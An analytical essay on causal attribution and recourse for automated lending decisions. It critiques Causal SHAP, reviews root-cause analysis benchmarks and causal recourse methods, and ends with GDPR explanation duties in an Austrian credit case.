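Learned graphs often contain errors, but causal attributions need a graph, and many organisations have nobody who can draw one. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns the graph from data and uses it to compute attributions. It differs from the similarly named causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, which assume that the analyst already knows the causal order. Causal SHAP is a good test case because its steps are explicit enough to trace how an error in the graph affects an applicant's scores.

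### From data to scores

The method has five steps:

1. PC learns a graph of the inputs and the outcome.
2. An algorithm called IDA estimates the strength of each arrow. Multiplying the strengths along a path gives the effect of an input by that path, and adding up all its paths to the outcome gives its total effect, W.
3. A causal value function sets the known inputs by intervention and draws each missing input from a normal distribution that depends on its direct causes. This gives each input a Shapley value φ, much like those of Heskes and colleagues.
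4. The method multiplies each Shapley value by the input's share of the total causal strength, γ.
5. It rescales the results so that they add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output.

The last two steps come to

$$\gamma_i = \frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|} \qquad \phi_i^{\text{final}} = \gamma_i\,\phi_i \times \frac{f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{\sum_j \gamma_j\,\phi_j}$$

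Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, developed IDA ("intervention calculus when the DAG is absent") for cases where the data leave several causal graphs possible. A DAG is a causal graph without cycles. If the graph is known, effects are linear and the noise is normal, the total effect of X on Y is the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and the direct causes of X. Including other variables can change the result. In one of their examples, a variable raises Y by 2 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through each of two other variables. Its total effect is 0.4, but a regression on all three variables gives it a coefficient of 2.

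IDA runs the appropriate regression for each graph in the equivalence class, and records an effect of zero if Y is a direct cause of X. In the lending market, data on group, employment and savings are consistent with three graphs, in which the effect of employment on savings is 0.8, 0 and 0.8. If every effect on the list is positive, the true effect is positive. The smallest absolute value on the list is a lower limit on the size of the true effect. IDA needs only the possible direct causes of X, so it doesn't have to list every graph. Maathuis and colleagues could therefore apply it to nearly the whole genome of a bacterium.

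Causal SHAP discards most of this information by using the mean of the possible effects as the strength of an arrow. If the bank has recorded only employment and savings, the possible effects are 0.8 and 0, and their mean, 0.4, is wrong in both graphs. The value function also requires the direct causes of every input, and Ng and colleagues do not explain what the method does when PC leaves a line without a direction.

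### Smoking, stress and coffee

The main demonstration uses invented data on lung cancer. Smoking and stress are independent, and both raise the risk of cancer and the amount of coffee a person drinks:

$$\text{risk} = 2 \times \text{smoking} + 1.2 \times \text{stress} + \text{noise} \qquad \text{coffee} = 2 \times \text{smoking} + \text{stress} + \text{noise}$$

Coffee does not affect the risk. PC recovered the correct graph from this dataset, which had 800 training cases. The table compares some of the resulting attributions with what the researchers call the ground truth.

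| Input | "Ground truth" | Causal SHAP | Independent SHAP | Asymmetric Shapley | Shapley Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.95 | 5.94 | 2.16 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 1.91 | 0.26 |
| Coffee | none given | 0.00 | 1.82 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Reported error | – | 0.017 | 1.636 | 3.279 | 8.804 |

Independent SHAP here means the marginal rule. Causal SHAP has by far the smallest error, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the "ground truth" is ordinary SHAP applied to smoking and stress alone. Deleting coffee by hand and running ordinary SHAP would therefore give a perfect score without any causal method. The researchers wrote the equations themselves, so they could have calculated the true effects directly instead.

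The paper labels the error "RMSE" (root mean squared error), but for five of the six methods tested, the figure matches the sum of the squared errors for smoking and stress. The actual RMSE of Causal SHAP would be about 0.09. The ranking of the methods stays the same, but coffee does not affect the reported error, even though it is the point of the experiment.

In a second invented dataset, diet and sleep affect body mass index, which in turn affects heart risk and mental health. Causal SHAP was again closest to the reference overall, but it gave sleep a value of 2.24, compared with 3.64 in the reference. The comparison left out body mass index, the only direct cause of heart risk.

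### Two medical datasets

Ng and colleagues also tested the method on real data on irritable bowel syndrome (368 people and 31 inputs) and colorectal cancer (22,901 people and 21 inputs). Nobody knows the correct attributions for these datasets, so they used an insertion test, which gives a model its inputs one at a time, starting with the ones the attribution ranks highest, and measures how well the model predicts. One measure is AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random person with the disease a higher score than a random person without it.

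Causal SHAP had the best AUROC on both datasets, but by margins much smaller than the variation between runs. For irritable bowel syndrome, it scored 0.8594 ± 0.0227, against 0.8589 ± 0.0244 for a version of the conditional rule, which uses no graph. The conditional rule was slightly ahead on the other two measures. For colorectal cancer, Causal SHAP scored 0.6271 ± 0.0190, against 0.6263 ± 0.0149 for Kernel SHAP, which ignores links between inputs. With five runs each, these results give no reason to think the learned graph helped.

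A larger margin would not have shown that the attributions were causally correct either. A method scores well on the insertion test by ranking highly the inputs that help the model predict, and the effects of a disease can predict it better than its causes do. A gut substance that changes because someone is ill could therefore rightly rank first in this test, even if a causal explanation should give it a score of zero.

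### Counting effects twice

The value function in step 3 already reflects the strength of each cause. Multiplying by causal strength in step 4 counts it again.

Suppose a model has learned the lung cancer equation exactly and ignores coffee. For someone one unit above average in both smoking and stress, the Shapley values are 2 and 1.2, which are also the true effects. Their shares of causal strength are 0.625 and 0.375. After weighting and rescaling, smoking gets 2.35 and stress gets 0.85. Smoking has 1.7 times the effect of stress but gets 2.8 times the score, because the method in effect squares the ratio.

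Rescaling can do worse damage when some inputs raise the output and others lower it. Take someone one unit above average in smoking and two units below in stress:

| | Smoking | Stress | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | −2.4 | −0.4 |
| After weighting | 1.25 | −0.9 | 0.35 |
| After rescaling | −1.43 | 1.03 | −0.4 |

The weighted scores sum to a positive number, but the final scores must sum to −0.4, so the method multiplies each weighted score by a negative number. Heavy smoking therefore appears to protect this person from lung cancer, and low stress appears dangerous. If the weighted scores summed to almost zero, the final scores could be arbitrarily large.

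Ng and colleagues say their method keeps the three properties that justify SHAP, including consistency, which requires that an input's score not fall when the model relies on it more. Their proof covers the scores before rescaling, and they say it is easy to see that it extends to the final scores. The example contradicts this extension, because smoking would score zero if the model ignored it but scores −1.43 when the model relies on it.

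Leaving out steps 4 and 5 would avoid all this, since the Shapley values from step 3 already add up correctly. But without the weights, coffee would no longer be guaranteed a score of zero.

### A zero for an input the model uses

PC finds no path from coffee to cancer, so coffee has no causal strength and Causal SHAP gives it a score of zero, however the model uses it. But Independent SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.82, which is only possible if the trained model uses it. The zero correctly reflects that coffee does not cause cancer, but it leaves out coffee's effect on this person's predicted risk.

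The scores must still add up to the model's output, so Causal SHAP assigns coffee's contribution to other inputs. Suppose a bank's model averages an applicant's savings and a rating of her postcode. The postcode has no effect on whether people repay, and savings have no effect on where people live. An applicant has savings of 0.2, slightly above average, and a postcode rating of −2, so the model's output is −0.9 and the bank refuses her. Marginal Shapley values are +0.1 for savings and −1 for the postcode. Even with a perfect graph, Causal SHAP gives the postcode 0 and her savings −0.9, although her savings raised the output.

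An auditor who wants to know what the bank did needs the marginal scores, which are faithful to the model. They matter most for a proxy, an input that carries information about something the model does not see, such as ethnicity. A proxy often has no effect of its own on the outcome, so Causal SHAP would tend to give it little or no weight. To judge whether the bank was right to use postcodes, the auditor also needs the causal claim that postcodes do not affect repayment. Using an input that isn't a cause can be reasonable, as with the glucose reading that helps to diagnose diabetes. But the auditor has to see both that the model relied on postcodes and that they do not affect repayment, and a single score that combines these facts hides the conflict between them.

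### One wrong arrow

Causal Shapley values without the extra weights avoid these problems, but they still depend on the graph. In the sample of 50 applicants described earlier, one failed test led PC to produce a graph in which savings cause employment. With that graph, the refused applicant's score for employment changes from −0.4 to 0, and her score for savings changes from −0.6 to −1. The error removes her work history from the explanation and changes the score for savings, even though the bank uses savings the same way in both graphs.

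Errors in the strength of arrows can grow along a path. If each of three arrows in a row is 20% too strong, the product of their strengths is 73% too large. In Causal SHAP, that error also affects every other input through the shared weights.

Missing arrows and surplus arrows lead to different mistakes. *Beyond Conditional Independence* analyses these mistakes for methods that look for the root causes of a change in a system. If the graph lacks arrows, the true causes alone may not be enough for a method to explain the change, so it has to name additional ones. If the graph has too many arrows, the method may accept too few causes. In lending, a missing arrow could lead the bank to list separate reasons for a refusal that all came from one event, such as losing a job.

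Researchers rarely measure how much such errors affect attributions. Witter and colleagues mention sensitivity to a wrong graph as future work, and Ng and colleagues also leave hidden common causes and uncertainty about the graph to future work.

### Reporting a range

A simple remedy is to calculate the attribution for every graph that fits the data and publish the range. *A practical guide to causal discovery with cohort data* (2021) suggests this for IDA, using the minimum and maximum as limits on the effect. For the refused applicant, the range depends on what the bank has recorded and what it knows.

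| What the bank has | Possible scores for employment | Possible scores for savings |
|---|---|---|
| Employment and savings only | −0.4 or 0 | −0.6 or −1 |
| The same, and family wealth may have raised both | Anything from −0.4 to 0 | Anything from −1 to −0.6 |
| Group as well | −0.4 or 0 | −0.6 or −1 |
| Group, and the knowledge that nothing causes it | −0.4 | −0.6 |

In the first three rows, the bank cannot honestly tell her whether her work history contributed to the refusal, but it can tell her that her savings accounted for at least 60% of the difference between her score and the average. In the last row, one uncontroversial fact about the world is enough to determine whether her work history contributed.

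Each graph gives a pair of scores, so a bank should not combine the extremes of the separate ranges. An employment score of −0.4 goes with a savings score of −0.6, and neither graph gives the pair (−0.4, −1). *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (2020) gives a larger example, in which an analyst sets two variables at once. The possible pairs of effects are (2, 1), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). Taking the largest value of each effect would give (3, 2), which is not one of the possible pairs.

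Shapley values require joint effects because calculating them involves setting many combinations of inputs. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) extends IDA to this case, which is harder because the method can no longer consider each input's immediate neighbours in isolation. For graphs with possible hidden causes, *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) uses upper and lower limits for effects that the data do not determine.

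The computation is short enough to repeat for many graphs. On the bowel data, PC took 0.26 seconds, IDA 1.56 seconds and the attributions for everyone 366 seconds. Repeating the whole process for 100 graphs would take about ten hours, or much less for a single disputed case.

More seriously, the range covers only the graphs that PC leaves open. In the sample of 50 applicants, the faulty test made PC orient every arrow, so the "range" for employment was exactly 0 and excluded the correct value of −0.4. The analyst should at least rerun PC on resampled data and report how often the graph changes. Even that would not reveal a violation of faithfulness or an unrecorded common cause that is present in every sample.

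### Averaging over graphs

Some recent methods give each possible graph a probability and average over the graphs instead of choosing one. *PRIM* (Lohse, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) does this for root-cause analysis, the search for the original source of a fault in a system. It uses a neural network trained on simulated systems with known faults. Given data from before and during a new fault, the network ranks the likely causes in about 7 milliseconds.

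They also prove that the root cause can be identifiable even when the graph is not, because a fault changes how one variable responds to its causes and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes or cycles, and that the fault's effects do not cancel out. It also requires data from before and after the fault. A bank that refuses someone usually lacks comparable data, such as records of the same person before something went wrong.

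Without such data, an average can be misleading. If the bank considers both directions between employment and savings equally likely, the average score for employment is −0.2, which is wrong whichever direction is true. Both graphs fit the data equally well, so the weights come entirely from the bank's prior opinion. An average helps an engineer decide which component to check first, but an applicant learns more from the two possible answers.

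The score that Urbaniak and colleagues propose for individual cases also comes with a probability distribution. But the score starts from a causal model that the analyst has already specified and fitted, so the distribution can be reassuringly narrow even if the graph is wrong.

### Faults with a known cause

Root-cause analysis also directly tests learned graphs, because engineers can break a component on purpose and see whether a method finds it. Large websites often consist of dozens of small programs (microservices) that call one another. When one slows down, the programs that depend on it slow down too.

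*Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) tested nine discovery methods on simulated data. The best F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra arrows, was 0.54. PC scored between 0.30 and 0.49 on graphs with 10 variables, and between 0.24 and 0.38 on graphs with 50. Scores were higher when direction did not count, so much of the difficulty lay in orienting the arrows.

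They then created faults such as memory leaks and network delays in three working demonstration systems, with 125 cases in each. Each method was scored by how often the faulty service was among its top k candidates, averaged over k from 1 to 5. On the largest system, a ticket-booking site with 64 services, random guessing scored 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the type of fault. Learning a graph with PC and ranking its variables with PageRank, an algorithm designed for web pages, scored 0.07 to 0.15. BARO, which only compares each measurement before and after the fault, scored 0.66 to 0.96 when told the exact time of the fault.

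A method called RCD scored 0.89 on ten-variable data from its inventors' own simulator but only 0.28 on data from another team's simulator. This is another reason to be cautious about Causal SHAP's success on equations that its inventors wrote.

In *The PetShop Dataset*, Hardt, Orchard and colleagues (2023) asked how much a known graph helps in finding the cause of a fault. They introduced 68 faults into a pet adoption site with 41 components, under three traffic patterns, and recorded measurements every five minutes. The table gives the share of faults for which each method ranked the true cause in its top three, averaged over six combinations of traffic pattern and problem type.

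| Method | Graph | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Traversal: find a faulty component whose own causes are normal | Given | 0.89 |
| CIRCA: test which component responds differently to its causes | Given | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual Shapley attribution | Given | 0.46 |
| Correlation with the symptom | None | 0.78 |
| RCD | Partly learned | 0.42 |
| ε-diagnosis: compare each component before and after | None | 0.10 |

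Traversal and CIRCA did well when given the graph, while RCD, which had to learn from the data instead, did much worse than plain correlation. Correlation had an advantage here because the symptom always appeared at the end of the causal chain and shared no common cause with other components. In a separate comparison on this dataset, Lohse and colleagues report 0.79 for PRIM and 0.78 for correlation, so PRIM's averaging over graphs helped very little.

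The counterfactual method in the table is the closest to the attributions proposed for automated decisions, and it did poorly even with the graph. Hardt and colleagues suggest that the site's availability varied too little in normal operation for the method to learn the equations. All the methods also reported root causes during periods when nothing was wrong. A bank's attribution software would likewise produce scores for any refusal, whether or not its causal model was informative about the case.

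Learned graphs did best in the largest of these tests. *RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects 735 faults of 11 types from the three demonstration systems. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (Pham, 2026) used it to compare 13 methods by how often their first suspect was correct. CIRCA was right 56% of the time with a graph learned by PC, while PageRank was right only 9% of the time with a graph learned the same way, so accuracy depended heavily on how the graph was used. CIRCA may owe much of its success to comparing data from before and after the fault. In the 2024 study, a method that made this comparison without any graph beat CIRCA on four of the five fault types in the largest system.

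The counterfactual method was right only 7% of the time, although Pham gave it dependencies recorded from the running systems. The best method, at 68%, was Pham's own. It learns no graph and relies on the fact that software faults tend to start inside a component, for example in its memory use, and spread through what other components can see, such as slow responses. Pham chose its settings on the same data, so 68% is probably somewhat too high. Its assumption about internal measurements also failed in about a third of cases.

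## When does a counterfactual explanation tell people what to change?

An applicant refused by a bank may care less about how much each factor contributed to the decision than about what to do next. Recourse is an action a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. Counterfactual explanations seem to supply it, because they name values that would have led to approval. But the applicant can change the entries in her file only by changing her circumstances, and one such change may alter several entries at once.

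### The nearest file that passes

The explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed come from a search for the smallest change to the file that reverses the decision:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; c(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge 0$$

Here x is the applicant's file, c(x, x′) measures how far another file x′ is from it, and the bank lends when the score f is at least 0. The refused applicant has savings of S = −1 and employment length of E = −1, and her score equals her savings. The nearest file that passes has S = 0 and the same E. This correctly describes how the software decides.

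The search for a counterfactual may change any input while holding the others fixed, which people often can't do. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves a cash loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 falls short by 0.5. If she can change only her income, the nearest application that would be approved has an income of 1.5. But people who earn more usually spend more. If she spends a share α of any extra income, she needs to earn 0.5/(1 − α) more. If she spends half of it, she needs to earn 1 more, which is twice the increase in the explanation, and if she spends all of it, no increase is enough.

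Ignoring such links can also make advice too demanding. Suppose another bank lends when E + S is at least 0. The smallest change to our applicant's file, measured by straight-line distance, raises both inputs by 1. But if each extra unit of employment adds 0.8 units of savings, raising employment by 1.11 is enough, because her savings then rise by 0.89 without further effort. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of advice to raise both salary and savings in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*. They also distinguish people who can add to their savings directly, perhaps by selling possessions, from people who can do so only by earning more, although the nearest passing file is the same for both.

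Budde and colleagues conclude that counterfactual explanations without a causal model are mainly useful for auditing. They can be very useful for that. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine event organisers turning someone away because a model predicts a high risk of Covid, partly from the person's country of origin. The explanation "Your predicted risk would have been lower if you came from another country" gives this person nothing they can change, but it is a good basis for a complaint.

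### Changing the applicant's circumstances

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, replaced edits to the file with interventions on the person's circumstances. Their method looks for the cheapest action do(X = x) after which the model would approve the person, counting everything that changes as a result. Predicting the result for one individual takes three steps. If employment causes savings, they go as follows for the refused applicant:

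1. **Infer the noise.** As before, the noise term for her savings is −0.2.
2. **Intervene.** Set her employment to some value e.
3. **Predict.** Her savings become 0.8e − 0.2, which reaches 0 when e = 0.25.

Her employment must therefore rise by 1.25, from −1 to 0.25. If savings cause employment instead, her savings stay at −1 whatever happens to her employment, and no change in employment helps. Raising her savings to 0 works in both cases, provided she can do it other than through her job.

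The first step requires the equation for savings as well as the graph. With only the graph, a bank can estimate average effects for people who resemble the applicant in the characteristics that the action doesn't change. In the lending market, 63% of people would have savings of at least 0 if their employment were 0.25, but the bank can't tell from that figure whether this applicant is one of them.

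Experiments may not help either, just as a trial could not show what would have happened to a particular patient. Plečko and colleagues construct two models that produce the same observational and experimental data, but the same action gets a certain person approved in only one of them. Such individual advice always depends on an assumption about the form of the equations, for instance that noise is additive.

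The method also requires information about what the person can change. Most systems exclude only what nobody can change, such as age. Budde and colleagues propose asking people beforehand which inputs they can act on and how hard each would be to change. In their tests on synthetic and real data, excluding the inputs a person couldn't change often made it much harder to find an action that worked and led to a realistic profile. Accounting for how hard people found each change was less of an obstacle, but the methods still sometimes recommended the changes people least wanted to make. The constraints also revealed differences between social groups in how realistic the advice was and how hard it was to follow. Those differences were hidden when the analysis treated everyone as equally able to act. A lender that doesn't ask people what they can change may be giving those with the least time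 and money advice that only others can follow.

### One action for several graphs

If the bank has recorded only employment and savings, its data fit an arrow in either direction, so it cannot tell whether the advice "stay in work longer" is sound or useless. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, look for a single action that works under every graph in an equivalence class, the set of graphs that the data cannot tell apart. In their opening example, a mortgage applicant has too little in savings and too much debt. Savings may reduce debt, or debt may prevent saving. The least demanding action under each graph fails under the other. A slightly more demanding action, which sets both savings and debt, succeeds under both graphs because the direction of the arrow no longer matters once both are set.

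Sometimes no action works in every causal graph that fits the data. Li and colleagues prove this for a person who can change only one input, when the model uses only a second input and it is unclear from the data which of the two affects the other. The refused applicant is in this position if she can change her employment but has no other way to raise her savings. The problem gets worse as more graphs fit the data. In an example built to show this, 20 graphs fitted the data and each of 100 people could change a single variable. A search that considered 15 of the graphs found an action for all 100 people. With 18 graphs it found one for 38 people, and with all 20 it found none.

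One compromise is to relax the rule and accept an action that works under most of the graphs. Li and colleagues compared the strict and relaxed rules on simulated people whom a model had refused. They fitted a separate set of equations for each graph, using 128 cases, and then checked each recommended action against the equations that generated the data. The table gives results per 1,000 refused people for two of their tests.

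| Test | Action must work under | People offered an action | Action worked | Action failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 20 variables | All 20 graphs | 341 | 251 | 90 |
| Chain of 20 variables | 16 of 20 | 436 | 184 | 252 |
| Loans, savings not directly adjustable | All 8 graphs | 19 | 17 | 2 |
| Loans, savings not directly adjustable | 4 of 8 | 202 | 186 | 16 |

On the chain, the relaxed rule offered an action to 95 more people, but 67 fewer people succeeded. The rule allowed an action to fail under four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be one of those four. The drop in successes also means that some people lost an action that would have worked. The search returns the least demanding action that meets its standard, so lowering the standard can replace an action that works with a less demanding one that fails.

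When Li and colleagues rechecked the 436 actions on new samples from the fitted models, all 436 passed under the relaxed rule, although only 42% worked. Under the strict rule, only 67% passed the same recheck, although 74% worked. A lender that relied on its own simulations would therefore have preferred the relaxed rule, even though its advice worked less often.

In the loan test, the relaxed rule was clearly better. People could change only their education, income or loan amount, and hardly any single change worked under all eight graphs. Requiring a change to work under four graphs instead of eight raised the number of successes from 17 to 186, and about nine in ten of the actions still worked. Li and colleagues suggest that relaxing the rule is most useful when people have few actions available. A real lender couldn't easily tell which of the two situations it was in, because it doesn't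 have the true equations needed to count successes.

Giving more plausible graphs extra weight helps only if the judgement of plausibility is right. In another test with 500 people, Li and colleagues put 80% of the weight on a wrong graph, chosen because it made actions look more effective than they were. The number of people offered an action rose from 205 under equal weights to 258, while the number who succeeded fell from 162 to 38. They recommend that any advice come with a list of the graphs under which it fails. Even the strict rule protects people only against the graphs included in the analysis, and the method assumes that no hidden common causes exist and that the researchers have supplied the right equivalence class.

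### Applying a second time

The three-step calculation keeps the applicant's noise term as it was on the day of the refusal, which is correct for working out what would have happened then. But someone who follows the advice applies again months or years later, when other things have changed too.

Plečko and colleagues illustrate the difference with a student who fails an exam and may retake it in two weeks. Attending office hours adds 1 to the score, and the pass mark is 1:

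$$\text{score} = \text{office hours} + 2 \times \text{ability} - \text{stress} + \text{sleep}$$

Ability, stress and sleep are unrecorded, independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The student skipped office hours and scored 0. The usual calculation infers that ability, stress and sleep added up to 0, keeps that total, adds 1 for office hours and predicts that the student would certainly pass. In two weeks, though, ability will be the same but stress and sleep will take new values, so the student's chance of passing is 50%.

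Knowing more about the hidden terms would change that figure. Suppose the student has an ability of 1 but was unusually stressed (1) and short of sleep (−1) before the first attempt. The score would still have been 0, but the chance of passing the second time would be 92%. (Plečko and colleagues give 76%, because their calculation counts ability once instead of twice.) An adviser who sees only the first score can't distinguish this student from a weaker one who had two good weeks.

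The same correction applies to the refused applicant. Suppose the noise in her savings has a correlation of 0.5 between one application and the next. If she raises her employment to 0.25, the value from the three-step calculation, her chance of getting the loan is about 58%. For a 90% chance, she would have to raise her employment by almost 2 instead of 1.25.

Ordinary lending data contain no information about this correlation because each person appears only once. Plečko and colleagues suggest that an analyst without better data try several values and report how much the answer changes. This works only if the hidden circumstances follow the same distribution the second time, and they might not. For example, people often do better on a second attempt at a standardised test, and a resit in a stressful period would lower everyone's score.

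Records of the same people before and after they acted on advice can fill much of this gap. An analyst can use them to estimate how much of the hidden state persists and to test whether the assumed form of the link between the two attempts fits. If circumstances have changed in general, the analyst can learn the new relationship directly, and the first attempt still helps predict the second. In a linear model where the noise on the two occasions has correlation ρ, using the first attempt multiplies the variance of the prediction error by 1 − ρ² in large samples, so a correlation of 0.8 removes 64% of the variance.

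The evidence that this works in lending is still thin. Plečko and colleagues used a dataset of 10,459 applicants for credit secured on their homes, but it contained no second applications, so they simulated them. With 500 simulated pairs, their test tended to reject a wrong assumption about how the two attempts were related. Real pairs would come only from people who followed the bank's advice after it refused them. If those people are more determined than other applicants, and determination also helps them succeed, the advice will look better than it is, and Plečko and colleagues' methods don't cover that case.

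### Better scores and better borrowers

So far, an action has counted as successful if the model would approve the person afterwards. But the bank uses its model to predict an outcome, such as whether people will repay. Suppose that savings help people repay because they cover a bad month. An applicant who saves more then becomes more likely to repay as well as more likely to be approved. If savings are only a sign of careful habits, a gift from a relative that added to her savings would get her the loan without making her more likely to repay it.

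König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup distinguish improvement, which changes the outcome being predicted, from gaming, which changes only the prediction. Their example is a hospital that admits visitors without a recent test only if a model predicts a low risk of Covid. Cough drops can get someone admitted by reducing a symptom that the model uses, but they don't make the person less likely to be infected. Causal recourse can still recommend gaming, because it follows the effects of an action on the model's inputs, and cough drops do reduce coughing.

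Improvement-focused recourse changes the condition that an action must meet:

$$\min_{a} \; \text{cost}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\bigl(Y = 1 \text{ after } a \mid x\bigr) \ge \gamma$$

Y is the real outcome, which equals 1 if the person repays or is free of infection, and γ is the required probability. Only causes of Y can change Y, so the method recommends vaccination and never recommends cough drops.

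The person still needs the model's approval, and improvement will usually lead to it if the model stays accurate after people act. Suppose the bank approves anyone whose predicted probability of repaying is above t, and the person's probability of repaying after acting is γ. The chance of approval is then at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), which is 90% when γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5. The bank's existing model stays accurate on average if people change only causes of the outcome and there are no hidden common causes.

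König and colleagues tested the three approaches on four simulated datasets. In one, a model predicted programming skill partly from activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse only recommended changes to the GitHub profile, such as more frequent updates, while the improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience. In all three datasets where gaming was possible, the first two methods made almost nobody better qualified. Their advice also often failed when the researchers trained another, equally accurate model on the same data, whereas the improvement-focused advice nearly always worked with the new model too.

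The drawback for applicants is that earning a degree takes years, while making extra updates takes an afternoon. König and colleagues also accept that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose. A bank could instead make gaming pointless by dropping inputs people can manipulate, but these are often among the best predictors, as symptoms are for infection.

The method also needs a larger causal graph, which must include the real outcome. The researchers gave their method correct causal knowledge, which a lender may not have. A lender that wrongly believes savings cause repayment would recommend saving, and applicants who followed that advice would still be gaming the model, because their scores would improve without making them more likely to repay.

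### When many people follow the advice

One person who follows the advice using a gift from a relative hardly affects a bank's data. But if thousands follow it, the bank will eventually retrain its model on their records. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study whether the advice is still valid after retraining. "Performative" means that giving the advice changes the facts it is based on.

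In their main example, a company uses a model to choose whom to interview for a programming job. A master's degree makes people better programmers, while a busy GitHub profile is an effect of being a good programmer. But software can add daily updates to a profile automatically. If many rejected applicants install it, a busy profile will stop being a sign of skill, the next model will give it less weight, and the company will reject the same people again.

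Advice to change a cause can also fail. In a second example, half the applicants have a degree. Of these, 55% are qualified, compared with 45% of the rest. Everyone with a degree has a busy profile, but people without a degree have one only if they are qualified. The company accepts any group in which at least half are qualified, so it rejects only the unqualified applicants without a degree. If they all get one, only 18% become qualified, because they were rejected for lacking an unrecorded trait, such as the ability to work independently, and most still lack enough of it. Once these new degree holders make up 20% of the training data, the share of qualified people among all degree holders falls to 43%. The new model then rejects everyone with a degree, including those who already had one.

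This can't happen if hidden circumstances are drawn afresh before the second application, or if the noise enters the equations in certain simple ways, such as by addition. An improvement-focused method that required even a 50% chance of becoming qualified wouldn't have recommended the degree here either. So the example supports setting a high standard for improvement, but gives little reason to prefer the other methods.

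König and colleagues also ran simulations in which a third of the new training data came from people who had followed the advice. In one based on real college admissions data, the model predicted first-year grades. After retraining, acceptance of people who had followed a nearest counterfactual or causal recourse fell by nearly 80%. Acceptance of people who had followed improvement-focused advice didn't change in this or any other setting. The researchers had made effects easier to change than causes, so the results indicate how badly the usual methods can fail, not how often they do. The researchers advise lenders and employers to recommend only actions that can improve a person's qualifications.

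A lender could also plan for the feedback when it builds the model. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, treat advice, response and retraining as a loop. The bank uses a linear score with weights w, and each applicant takes the action that raises the score most after subtracting the cost of the effort. With quadratic costs, that action is

$$a^{*} = \frac{\kappa}{2}\, C^{-1} G_x\, w$$

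where C contains the costs, G_x describes how a change in one input spreads to the others, and κ measures how strongly people respond. The actions change both the inputs and the real outcomes, and the bank then refits w to the new data. A model is stable if this refitting gives back the same weights. Under a stable model, retraining no longer overturns earlier advice.

The researchers prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if people respond weakly enough. On simulated loan data, retraining settled quickly when κ, the strength of the response, was small, but never settled when κ was 5, 10 or 15. On records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, it settled for every value they tried. The stable model's advantage in accuracy over one that ignored the feedback grew as the response got stronger. The proof is of little practical use for now, because on both datasets it guarantees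 a stable model only when κ is below about 0.00000001.

The framework is better suited to planning a lending policy than to advising an individual. The applicant's file x doesn't appear in the formula, so everyone gets the same advice. The real outcome doesn't appear in it either, so a stable model can still reward some gaming. Avasarala and colleagues argue that accounting for causal effects reduces the incentive to game, but their main experiments measure convergence and prediction error, which are only indirect evidence of that. They also assume that the bank knows the causal graph.

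### What a lender owes when advice fails

Suppose the applicant follows the bank's advice and reapplies two years later, but the bank refuses her again because it has retrained its model. In their 2022 paper, König and colleagues argue that advice should either stay valid indefinitely or come with a clear expiry date. A bank could keep its advice valid by judging her under the old model. But if the advice didn't make her more likely to repay, such a guarantee is "a binding commitment to misclassification", and the bank ends up with bad loans. Without a guarantee, her effort is wasted. Advice that makes applicants more likely to repay mostly avoids this choice, because any accurate model should reflect the improvement.

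The bank chooses to retrain its model, so it seems right that the bank should bear the consequences, at least until a date it has announced. But if the advice gave her a 58% chance of acceptance and she was unlucky, the bank has done nothing wrong, provided it told her the odds. König and colleagues suggest stating the odds as a minimum probability of acceptance for people who share certain characteristics with the applicant, and naming those characteristics.

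A wrong causal graph is a harder case, because the bank chose the graph and the applicant couldn't check it. If the bank told her to stay in work longer and employment turns out not to affect savings, she has lost years because of the bank's assumption. A bank that can't determine the direction of the arrow between employment and savings could still tell her that savings of 0 would have got her this loan, that the same rule will apply until a stated date, and that it doesn't know whether working longer would raise her savings. If work is the only thing she can change, the bank has no reliable advice to give her and should say so.

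## What must be explained to a person who was refused?

A bank can usually find out why its software refused an applicant, though it may be unable to say whether staying longer in a job would have raised her savings. Explanation duties in Europe and the United States mostly concern the software, and rarely require a lender to explain how an applicant came to have her savings or work history.

### A phone contract for ten euros

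The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. Where Article 22 allows such decisions, it generally gives the person the right to request human intervention, express her point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers argued for years about how much information that meant.

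An Austrian case partly clarified what must be explained. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit reference agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was nevertheless good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR by not explaining the assessment. The court enforcing the ruling then asked the EU's highest court exactly what the agency had to tell her.

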